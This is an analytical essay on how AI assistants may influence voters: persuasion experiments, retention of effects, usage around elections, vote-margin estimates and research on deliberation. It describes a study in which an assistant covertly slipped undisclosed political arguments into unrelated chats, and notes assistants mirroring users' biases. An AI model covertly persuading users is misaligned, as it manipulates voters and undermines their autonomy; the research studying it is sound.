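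One of the journal's referees had criticized the American election study for measuring only what people said. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed that weakness in a separate experiment on charitable giving. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with seven pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. An AI conversation can therefore change behavior as well as stated opinions, although donating part of £1 is a much smaller decision than choosing a government.

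### When nobody asks about politics

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that a political or charitable appeal took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured what happened without that guarantee. They built an assistant similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

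For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant set up for stealth persuasion, which means it slipped undisclosed arguments into ordinary conversations about other topics. The arguments opposed each person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

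Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. These are shifts of 0.05 and 0.49 points on the five-point answer scale, or about 1 and 12 points out of 100, since the scale has four steps from end to end. The 12-point shift is close to the 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found with a different topic in a different country, which makes it unlikely that either result was a fluke.

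The researchers also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. They estimated that stealth persuasion would change the vote by one percentage point and that the overt conversation would change it by 21. The second figure is larger than 12 because a small change in opinion can change a vote. They counted neutral answers as votes against the payment, so moving one step from "neutral" to "somewhat support" counted as a changed vote.

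Stealth persuasion had so little effect partly because most people seldom encountered it. The researchers chose basic income for its connection to everyday concerns, but people rarely talked about anything that led naturally to it. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Other political topics would have provided even fewer opportunities, with immigration at 0.3% and abortion at 0.04%. The assistant also had to pass up many opportunities to avoid suspicion, and it brought up basic income in only 11% of the conversations where it had an opportunity to do so.

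After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to every group's assistant, which raised the share to 60%. The topic would probably come up less often in ordinary use, because participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

Low exposure can't fully explain why the stealth effect was so small. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, they moved by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51), less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would offer the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those expected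 to offer the fewest, but they moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

The arguments were probably too brief. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. Longer or more frequent arguments would have been easier to notice, and even these brief ones made the stealth group slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

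A voter who asks an assistant about two candidates for judge falls somewhere between these situations. She raised the topic herself, so she will get a full answer rather than a passing remark, but the assistant has no assigned side to argue for. Semra Sevi and colleagues studied a closer case, a voting chatbot designed to give balanced information. It raised people's knowledge but hardly changed how they evaluated the parties. The overt experiments therefore seem to measure what an AI can do when someone has set it to persuade, not its effect whenever a voter learns from it. Still, the average change in party evaluations could be small because voters moved in opposite directions, and a voter choosing between two judges may know nothing about them and have no party label to go by.

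The table puts the main results on a common scale. For the election experiments, it halves the gap between opposing AIs.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Reported difference | Approximate effect of one AI, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Two opposing AIs | 2.9 points | 1.4 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | Two opposing AIs | 10.0 points | 5 |
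| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Two opposing AIs | 9.9 points | 5 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | Persuasive AI and unrelated chat | About 13 points | 13 |
| Velez and colleagues, one overt conversation | Persuasive AI and unrelated chat | 0.36 standard deviations | 12 |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth | Modified and unmodified assistant | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 |

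Political advertising had smaller average effects in experiments from before 2025. Vargiu and Nai put its effect on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But most of the larger figures in the table come from policy questions, so comparing them with advertising can mislead. The American presidential experiment is the closest match to most advertising research, and its effect was far smaller than the effects on policy.

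### Voters in the middle

None of these averages is specifically about undecided voters. The closest evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. They divided 501 people by their initial support on a 100-point scale into strong opponents (below 20), strong supporters (above 80) and a middle group.

In the middle group, people who talked with an AI in favor of the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than people who talked with one against it. This gap again combines persuasion in both directions, averaging about 11 points each way. Compared with a neutral conversation, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. Those two shifts average about ten points, so people in the middle were apparently no easier to move than people at the ends.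 However, with only 193 people in the middle group and 99 strong opponents, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Whether a shift in opinion changes a vote depends on where the voter starts. An 11-point shift takes a voter from 45 to 56, past the middle of the scale, while a strong opponent who moves 15 points, from 10 to 25, still votes no. If 100 voters are spread evenly along the scale and an AI moves all of them up by 11 points, about 11 change sides, all of whom began just below the midpoint. Undecided voters could therefore supply most of the changed votes even if they are no more persuadable than anyone else.

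Velez and colleagues found tentative evidence that people near the middle are also easier to move. Their overt conversation had a somewhat smaller effect on people whose initial view of basic income was further from neutral. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the pattern was no longer reliable once they excluded people who started exactly at neutral.

There is even less evidence on how an AI's influence changes as an election approaches. According to the referees, the American presidential experiment ran from August 22 to November 2, 2024, which would allow a comparison between early and late conversations, but its published regressions don't include the number of days left. The Massachusetts experiment found large effects in the final week before the vote, which shows that a late conversation can still move people on an unfamiliar question, just as late campaign contact has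 more effect on ballot measures than on general elections.

### What remains after months

Retention is the share of an immediate persuasion effect that remains at a later measurement. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% responded. They concluded that retention was about a third, but the true share could well be lower because of how they calculated it.

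The researchers used how far each person's answer moved during the conversation to predict how far it would be from the starting point at the follow-up. The result was 0.34, meaning that a person who moved ten points further than another was predicted to be 3.4 points further from their starting point a month later. This figure is hard to interpret because people's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the AI. Suppose a voter's real position is 30, but she carelessly marks 25 before the conversation, then 30 afterwards and again a month later. The data would show a five-point change that lasted in full, even though the AI had no effect on her.

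The researchers included the first answer in their calculation, but that doesn't remove this problem. They supported their method with simulations, but in these they assumed that every difference between the first two answers was an effect of the conversation. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly at the follow-up avoids the problem. That comparison gave a retention of 26%, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

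The results for vote choice were similarly uncertain. Immediately after the conversation, people in the pro-Harris group were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people in the pro-Trump group, and at the follow-up the difference was still 3.0 points. The corresponding difference for Trump fell from 2.2 points to zero. It is hard to see why one effect would last almost completely and the other disappear, so chance probably explains much of the contrast.

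The 2025 *Science* study found slightly higher retention, between 36% and 42% after a month. The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the policy proposals five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% remained. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

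These figures rule out the simplest kind of fading, in which an effect loses the same fraction of its strength every day. A radioactive material decays in this way, and a single number, its half-life, describes the whole process. The half-life follows from the share left after a given time:

half-life = time × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ share left)

If a third of an effect remains after 30 days, its half-life is about 19 days (30 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3). After ten months, or nearly 16 half-lives, about 1/60,000 of the effect would remain. An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to 0.0002 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9. One referee gives the delay in the American study as 41 days rather than 30, which would raise the half-life to about 26 days but still leave only 0.03% of the effect after ten months.

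A constant half-life calculated from the later measurement doesn't fit either. If 14% of the effect remains after ten months, the half-life is about 106 days, and 82% should have remained after one month. The studies with a one-month follow-up found only about half that or less. If these effects all fade in the same way, the loss must be fast at first and slower later.

The early and late figures may not be comparable, because they come from different studies. The American follow-up concerned presidential candidates, whom people heard about every day, while the longest follow-up concerned British policy proposals that many people may not have thought about again. An effect on candidate preference could disappear in ten months. A study that measured the same people after a day, a week, a month and a year would show how long the effect lasts much better than a comparison between separate studies.

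Velez and colleagues did measure one group repeatedly, though over a shorter period. In a pilot before the main experiment, some participants' assistants argued that social media is good for mental health. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later, and between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth to the eighth week. By the ninth week it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to show whether the decline was slowing.

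### What remains on voting day

If an assistant persuades a voter on the evening before the election, the effect has to last only until she votes the next morning. Her vote stays the same even if she later drifts back to her earlier view. If she votes by mail, the effect has to last only until she sends her ballot.

Whether part of an effect lasts for months hardly matters over such short periods. The table compares two curves that both leave a third of the effect after 30 days. In the first, the whole effect has a half-life of 19 days. In the second, which also matches the ten-month result, 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest has a half-life of two weeks.

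| Time between conversation and vote | Share left, single half-life | Share left, part permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 96% | 96% |
| 7 days | 77% | 75% |
| 14 days | 60% | 57% |
| 30 days | 33% | 33% |
| 300 days | 0.002% | 14% |

The figures for the first two weeks are extrapolations, since the follow-ups used to fit the curves took place after a month or more. Much of the effect could disappear within hours, for example if a voter repeats an argument to her family and they point out its flaws.

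The stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues offers some indirect evidence on these first days. Among people who had started a conversation that offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure of 0.034. Among people who had started one in the seven days before the survey, it was 0.059. We would expect this pattern if arguments lose much of their influence within a week.

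The researchers warn against treating these estimates as causal. They did not randomly assign people to have a conversation about money or work just before the survey, and those who had one may have differed from the rest, for instance by using the assistant more or caring more about economic questions. Only 24% of the people who completed the survey had an opening in the last 24 hours, and the researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the main results. Even in this group, the effect was less than a third as large as the effect of the overt conversation.

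If the curves are roughly right, a conversation on the last evening changes almost three times as many votes as an equally persuasive one a month earlier. But the later conversation may be less persuasive, because the voter may already have heard most of the arguments. Kalla and Broockman give this explanation for the near-zero effects of late campaign contact in general elections. The late conversation would lose its advantage if its immediate effect were only about a third of the earlier one's. That could well happen in a presidential race after a year of campaigning. It is much less likely in a contest between two judges, because a voter who knew nothing about them a month earlier probably still knows nothing on the last evening.

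## When voters ask assistants, and when the answers could change a result

An argument that a voter hears the evening before an election has little time to fade. But late advice can change a result only if enough undecided voters ask for it.

### Requests before and on Election Day

The most detailed figures on when people ask come from *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The paper draws on 250,000 conversations from one week in early autumn. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, which is roughly one in 50 of the election conversations. In a sample of this size, 0.01% is at most 25 conversations, so the true share could easily be 50% higher.

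On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations were about elections or voting, about ten times the autumn share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share touching on politics of any kind rose much less, to about 10%. If Anthropic used the same definitions both times, other political conversations stayed near 5%, and the election accounts for almost all of the increase. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue.

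Some of the people who asked on Election Day had already voted, and others were following the results. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) compared American conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race. People raised politics about as often after the call as before, although they expressed more opinions and stronger feelings. A total for the whole day therefore overstates how many voters were still choosing.

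Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at just over 1% of total use in the weeks before that year's vote. That figure averages over several weeks and covers the company's other products as well as the consumer app, so the 2026 peak doesn't show a fivefold increase over 2024.

Comparing states gives better evidence that an approaching vote causes people to ask assistants more about politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, uses data from April and May 2026. Eight of the states with congressional primaries in May had enough conversations for Anthropic to release figures. In those states, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. A primary raised this share by about 20%, according to the paper's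 estimate.

With only eight states, chance could produce a difference like that. But of the 210 topics in the data, only two had a larger increase in the May-primary states relative to the others, and related subjects such as geopolitics and personal finance showed no similar increase. The true effect may well be larger than 20%. Google searches for "primary election" had already risen in the eight states in April, so some people had probably begun asking Claude about the primary before the comparison started. A monthly average also hides any peak on primary day.

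In the same data, taxes were the subject of 0.34% of conversations in April, when American tax returns are due, and 0.14% in May. That drop is about twice as large as the effect of a primary. People seem to bring many kinds of task to an assistant when a deadline forces them to act, and to stop once it has passed.

The political share in this analysis is less than a tenth of the 5.75% that Anthropic reported a few months later, even though both figures describe Claude users in the United States. This is probably because the Free Systems figure covers only conversations mainly about politics, while Anthropic's autumn figure includes any conversation that touched on it. Changes within one dataset are therefore safer to interpret than differences between datasets.

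### From conversations to voters

Surveys suggest far more use than the 0.01% figure does. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults about the week before the 2024 general election. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 32% of chatbot users had looked for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters.

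Much of the gap comes from counting people in one case and conversations in the other. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations with an assistant in a week, and 320 of them ask one question about the election. Then 32% of users have asked about the election, but 1.6% of conversations are about it. At the same rate of use, the 0.51% in Anthropic's autumn figures would be about 100 conversations, from at most about 10% of users. The 0.01% would be two conversations, so about one user in 500 would have asked for a choice that week. The figure of 20 conversations is invented, and the shares of users estimated from Anthropic's data change in proportion to it.

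The British survey also asked a broader question, so its 13% includes people who used an assistant only to check a party's position on immigration, for example. The survey covers 2024, when fewer people used chatbots and the models were weaker, so it doesn't show how many British voters would ask today.

Before the October 2025 Dutch election, the AlgoSoc research consortium asked 1,220 people how likely they were to consult ChatGPT or a similar tool about candidates, parties or election issues. De León, Votta and colleagues report that 10% said they were likely to and 13% said they might. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17.2% were likely to ask, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older. People don't always carry out such intentions. The researchers suspect that the true figure is higher, because some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit they would ask. They extrapolate to 1.8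 million citizens, which looks too high for voters because it is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children.

Neither survey shows how requests build up from day to day. The nearest evidence comes from voting advice applications, tools such as the Dutch StemWijzer that use a published method to match a user's answers on policy questions to the parties' positions. According to de León and colleagues, earlier research found that many people turn to these tools only days before an election, and they expect the same of chatbots. That is plausible, but unlike voting advice applications, chatbots are also used for things unrelated to elections, so some political questions will come up earlier, in the middle of something else.

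The conversation data also leave out most of the relevant voters. Anthropic's figures cover only Claude, so they miss people who ask ChatGPT or Gemini, or who read AI-written answers at the top of search pages. They also include people who can't or don't vote. Zu analyzed 4.3 million conversations with several companies' assistants, but only ones that users agreed to release or made public. Of these, 3.9% were political. People may well keep their voting decisions out of a public record.

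None of these sources records whether the person asking was still undecided, so they don't distinguish a committed supporter looking for arguments from a voter who is still undecided the night before the election. Researchers therefore know much more about when people ask than about when an answer could change a vote.

### Judges, ballot measures and long ballots

Anthropic found in its review of the midterms that requests to compare the options or pick one were far more common for ballot measures, judicial elections and other contests that get little attention. Late leaflets and canvassing also had their clearest effects in these low-information contests.

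In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage. A voter who has read about the candidates for governor all summer may want to check one fact, but if she doesn't recognize either candidate for a court seat, she may not know what to ask except which one to pick.

Prominent contests can be hard to research too. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat, faced 61 candidates for governor, according to *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a July 2026 New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. He uploaded his ballot, asked Claude which candidates best matched his values, narrowed the field to two and then asked about strategy. He finished the ballot in less than half an hour.

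A voter who uploads a photo of a whole ballot may get advice on every judge listed, even if they would never have opened a chatbot to ask about one. Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot because it listed dozens of local contests. Claude at first declined to say whom to vote for, but after she asked it to find progressive groups and suggest strategic options, it linked to voter guides and described each race. When voters upload whole ballots, the share who receive advice on an obscure race could be close to the share who receive it on the race for governor.

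The photograph also means that the voter is asking when she sits down with her ballot. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and filled in his ballot on the spot. He estimated that this took an hour, compared with about 20 hours at the previous election. A voter with a mail ballot may do this weeks before Election Day. Adam Johnson of West Virginia told NPR that he spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT one evening in September.

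Reporters looked for people who had used an assistant, so these accounts can't show how common the practice is. In the Free Systems analysis, only 3% of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation. But those conversations took place in April and May and covered every political subject, including questions about how a bill works.

### An estimate for a two-way race

The pieces fit together in a simple formula for a race between two candidates, A and B:

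change in margin = 2 × voters × share undecided × share of those who ask × net shift × retention

The margin is the difference between the two candidates' vote totals. The share undecided is measured at the time of the conversation. The net shift is how far the assistant raises A's share of the vote among the undecided people who ask, measured right after they ask. Because this is a change in votes, a five-point move on a 100-point rating scale is not necessarily a five-point net shift. Retention is the share of the net shift that remains when those people vote.

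The 2 is there because a voter who switches from B to A changes the margin by two votes, taking one from B and giving one to A. If she would otherwise have left the race blank, the margin changes by only one vote, and voters leave obscure contests blank often enough for this to matter.

Here are three cases, each with a million voters. Every input is illustrative.

| | Major race, last day | Major race, a month earlier | Low-information contest, last day |
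|---|---|---|---|
| Share undecided | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of those who ask | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| Net shift | 5 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| Retention | All | One third | All |
| Change in margin | 1,300 votes | About 1,080 votes | 10,000 votes |

In the first case, 100,000 voters are undecided on the last day and 13,000 of them ask an assistant. A five-point net shift moves 650 votes from B to A, which changes the margin by 1,300 votes, or 0.13% of all votes cast. In the low-information contest, 25,000 people ask. If the assistant's answers raise A's share of their votes from 50% to 70%, the margin changes by one percentage point.

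The inputs are only loosely tied to evidence. The 13% is the British figure, which covers a whole week, all eligible voters and every kind of relevant information. Undecided voters might ask more often than others, or less often if many of them are disengaged. The five-point shift is close to what Lin and colleagues found for one of the two AIs in their Canadian experiment, but they had instructed the AI to persuade. An ordinary assistant that leans slightly one way might produce a much smaller shift, or none.

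The formula is a product of its inputs, so halving any one of them halves the result. This table varies one input at a time in the last-day case, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Change in margin | High value | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 100,000 | 130 | 5 million | 6,500 |
| Share undecided | 6% | 780 | 12% | 1,560 |
| Share of those who ask | 2% | 200 | 30% | 3,000 |
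| Net shift | 1 point | 260 | 7 points | 1,820 |
| Retention | 75% | 975 | 100% | 1,300 |

The two values for the undecided are Le Pennec and Pons's figures for the day before the election; the higher one includes voters who named a choice but later reported voting differently. The range for how many undecided voters ask an assistant is a guess, and it matters most. With a million voters, the margin moves by 18 votes if all the other inputs are at their low values and by about 5,000 if they are all at their high values. The formula can't show whether assistants have changed a particular election, but it does show that researchers most need to measure how many undecided voters ask.

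The estimate of 10,000 votes in the low-information contest is just as sensitive to its assumptions. The 20-point shift is a high estimate of the assistant's influence, since the leaflets in North Carolina moved support for a judicial candidate by roughly nine points. A nine-point shift would reduce the change in the margin to 4,500 votes. If only 1% of undecided voters ask, the change falls to 2,000, and if everyone whose vote changed would otherwise have skipped the race, it falls to 5,000. Each of these results is still larger than the 1,300 votes in the major race.

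### Why the peak may come earlier

The first two cases in the table differ by only about 220 votes, even though advice given a month before the election loses two-thirds of its effect. More people are undecided at that point, which makes up for most of the loss. With everything else equal, the earlier conversations matter more whenever

retention > share undecided on the last day ÷ share undecided earlier

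Here the threshold is 10% ÷ 25%, or 40%. The available estimates of retention after about a month range from 26% to 42%, which would put the earlier change between 845 and 1,365 votes. The evidence is too imprecise to say whether retention in a real election would be above or below the threshold.

Early voting further reduces the importance of the last day, because people who have already voted are no longer undecided. In 2024, 34% of American voters voted in person on Election Day. If the same share of the million voters have yet to vote on the last day, and 10% of them are undecided, the margin moves by about 440 votes instead of 1,300. The reduction would be smaller if undecided voters tend to vote later, which seems likely.

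The timing of requests has the opposite effect, because election conversations with Claude were about ten times as common on Election Day as in early autumn. If requests from undecided voters rose as steeply, only 1.3% of those voters would ask a month before Election Day, and the margin would change by about 108 votes. Their requests probably rose less steeply, since the Election Day total includes people who had already voted.

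Conversations on earlier days can also have more effect in total than those on the last day. Suppose 13% of undecided voters ask on the last day and another 13% ask during the preceding month. If on average 20% of the electorate is undecided during that month and 60% of the effect lasts until the vote, the earlier conversations move the margin by 1,560 votes. That is more than the last day does, although no single earlier day has nearly as large an effect.

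The immediate shift may also shrink during a long presidential campaign, which would put the last-day figure well below five points, but it is less likely to shrink in a judicial race. A late peak is therefore most likely in low-information contests, where voters don't ask until they have the ballot in front of them and still know almost nothing then.

### Errors that cancel and leans that add up

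The net shift can be zero even when an assistant changes thousands of votes. Suppose 30% of the 13,000 people who ask on the last day switch from B to A because of the answer, and 25% switch from A to B. More than 7,000 votes change, but the net shift is five points and the margin moves by 1,300 votes. If 30% switch each way, the margin doesn't move.

An assistant's mistakes affect the result much more when they tend to favor the same candidate. Suppose 1,600 voters choose the wrong candidate, by their own standards, because an assistant misdescribed someone's record. If each error is independent and equally likely to help either side, most of them cancel. The typical imbalance is the square root of the number of errors, or 40 voters, which moves the margin by about 80 votes. If every error helps candidate A, the margin moves by 3,200 votes.

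The difference grows with the number of people who ask. With 160,000 such errors, independent errors would typically move the margin by about 800 votes, while errors that all help A would move it by 320,000. Even if only 55% of the original 1,600 errors help A and the rest help B, the margin moves by 320 votes on average, four times the typical effect of independent errors.

An assistant probably makes similar errors in many conversations. All copies of a model have the same parameters, the numbers set during training, so a model that overrates one type of candidate will tend to do so in every conversation. Copies that search the web for information about the same judge will also find mostly the same few pages. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social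 media, because their views are easier to find. According to the same article, campaign strategists have started publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. A campaign that succeeds at this could influence many answers at once.

Different companies' assistants may share a lean too, since they learn from overlapping text. The Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots in 2025 and found that the same two parties came out on top in more than 56% of cases, as de León and colleagues report. If the assistants lean in different directions, their effects partly cancel, and the net effect depends on how many voters use each one.

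Friends and relatives also give biased advice, but they disagree with one another, so much of their influence on a result cancels out. A biased assistant is more like a newspaper endorsement, because thousands of people get the same recommendation. But newspaper readers generally know that an endorsement is a recommendation, and rival papers can argue with it. An assistant's bias is spread across many private conversations, so it is harder for anyone outside the company that runs the assistant to see.

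David Rand, a professor at Cornell University who studies AI persuasion, told the Times that AI tends to mirror its users' biases. This habit should have little effect on the margin between candidates. If an assistant mostly tells A's supporters that A is good and B's supporters that B is good, people on both sides become more confident but few change their votes. When a voter knows nothing about either candidate, the assistant has less to mirror, so its own lean can matter more.

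A shared answer need not be a mistake, either. Taylor wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two places in the open primary. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman, which was reasonable advice given that goal. If thousands of like-minded voters had asked the same question and received the same answer, a large block of votes could have shifted from Raman to Bass. Accurate information can have the same effect. If one candidate for judge has a record of misconduct and every assistant reports it, the net shift may be very large, and most people would consider that an improvement. The formula measures how far the result moves, but not whether the voters were better informed.

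### One person's choice and the result of an election

An election's result changes only if the margin shifts by more than the losing candidate's deficit. A shift of 1,300 votes towards candidate A doesn't change the result if A would have won anyway or would have lost by 5,000.

A rough calculation shows how often a shift in votes would change the winner. If the margin in a race with a million voters is, without any assistant, equally likely to fall anywhere between a ten-point win for A and a ten-point win for B, the possible margins span 200,000 votes. A shift of 1,300 votes would then change the winner in 0.65% of such races, or about one in 150, and a shift of 10,000 votes would change it in 5%, or one in 20. The size of the electorate doesn't affect these percentages, because the range of margins and the shift are both proportional to the number of voters.

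American ballots contain many low-information contests, so a one-in-20 chance of changing each result could add up. If 100 judicial elections or ballot measures matched the third case, about five would have a different result, and probably few people would notice. Real margins are not spread so evenly, and the chance would be lower in lopsided races. The estimate also assumes that assistants favor one side in each contest, though not necessarily the same party or type of candidate every time.

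None of this arithmetic is relevant to the individual voter. If she knows nothing about the two candidates for judge and follows the assistant's suggestion, the assistant has effectively decided her vote, whether or not the race is close or another voter receives the opposite advice. Independent errors can lead thousands of people to vote for candidates they would have rejected had they known more, yet leave every election result unchanged. A shared lean of a few points can change a close result even if most people who asked would have voted the same way without the assistant.

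## Whether last-minute advice bypasses deliberation

A voter who follows an assistant's suggestion about two judges she has never heard of may have stopped thinking for herself, or she may have made good use of the little time she had. Her ballot would look the same either way, so researchers need a testable definition of deliberation.

### Testing for deliberation

A voter deliberates if she encounters reasons relevant to her choice, can weigh them, and could reject the advice. Advice bypasses deliberation when it changes her choice without her weighing reasons she could recognize and assess.

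Researchers can test each part of the definition. They can ask a voter afterwards what the reasons were, to see whether she took them in. They can give strong reasons to some voters and weak ones to others, to see whether voters weigh them. If both groups change their minds equally often, the quality of the reasons made no difference. They can also sometimes give a voter advice that is wrong by her own standards, such as recommending a candidate who opposes most of what she said she wanted, to see whether she can reject it.

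The test with wrong advice measures something close to what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A person over-relies on the AI by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice.

People also use advice in different ways. Suppose the assistant reports that candidate A was reprimanded for delaying trials and recommends candidate B.

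| Use of the advice | What the voter does | What would change her vote |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Decides that delays matter to her and chooses B | Different facts about the candidates |
| Shortcut | Follows the recommendation because the assistant was accurate about the mayoral race, which she knows well | Evidence that the assistant is unreliable |
| Substitute for judgment | Votes for B because the assistant named B | A different name in the answer |

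A voter who takes a shortcut still deliberates, but about the adviser instead of the candidates, and she could explain why she trusts that adviser. A voter bypasses deliberation only when she substitutes the advice for her own judgment. Researchers could identify such a voter by reversing the recommendation while keeping the facts the same, then showing her that the assistant had made mistakes about the mayor. If she still follows the reversed recommendation, she is neither weighing the facts nor judging the source.

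### What a deadline could change

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in the 1980s that a message can persuade by two routes. On the central route, a person thinks about the arguments, so whether they persuade her depends on how good they are. On the peripheral route, she relies on simple cues, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. She takes the central route only if she is motivated and able to think about the message.

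In a 1984 experiment, students read three or nine arguments for a proposal, either all good or all bad. The number of arguments mattered more to students the proposal would not affect, and the quality mattered more to those it would affect.

A deadline could push a voter towards either route. It leaves her less time to think, which favors the peripheral route. But it also gives her a reason to think about a judicial race she has ignored for months, because the ballot is now in front of her.

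In the 1990s, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described another effect of deadlines. Time pressure strengthens what they called the "need for closure", the wish to end uncertainty with a definite answer, whatever it is. People then tend to seize on the first answer that seems good enough and hold on to it, ignoring what they learn afterwards.

This implies that a deadline affects voters differently depending on what they already think. The theory predicts that a voter with no opinion about the judges will seize on whatever the assistant tells her first. If she already prefers one candidate for mayor, the same pressure should make her cling to that preference and dismiss advice against it. The theory's prediction is less clear for a voter who is torn between two candidates she knows well.

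### Asking first or thinking first

Anchoring is people's tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive. If a voter asks an assistant before forming her own view, its answer could become her anchor. A deadline makes her more likely to ask first, because doing so saves time.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the order of AI advice on 70 American physicians. They scored the physicians' answers to written cases based on real patients, which covered possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. One randomly assigned group could use a version of GPT-4 with special instructions from the start. The other group answered first with conventional resources such as medical search tools, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise.

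Physicians who saw the AI's opinion before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, where physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

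Although anchoring is considered a bias, physicians who stayed close to the AI's answer usually gained, because the AI scored 87% on its own. Anchoring on a good adviser improves decisions but makes a person less able to catch the adviser's mistakes. Among physicians who saw the AI second, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Having physicians answer before they consulted the AI had an unexpected drawback, because the AI anchored on their answers. The physicians pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI anchored on them even though the researchers had instructed it to analyze the case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not.

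A voter who tells an assistant which way she is leaning may therefore get her own opinion back. She could avoid this by writing down her view and not mentioning it when she asks, but this doesn't help a voter who has no view because she knows nothing about either judge.

### Experiments against the clock

Everett and colleagues didn't vary how much time the physicians had. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

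Research on advice often measures influence like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. An expert who first estimates 20%, receives an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has a weight of advice of 0.5. In typical experiments, people move only about 30% of the way. Moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate.

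Using a variant of this measure, Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Giving more weight to advice when hurried can be rational. The experts' own estimates were worse under the countdown, so they had good reason to trust themselves less. Suppose the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried expert's, and the two erred independently. The most accurate combination of their estimates would then give the AI a weight of 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, an increase as large as the one in the experiment.

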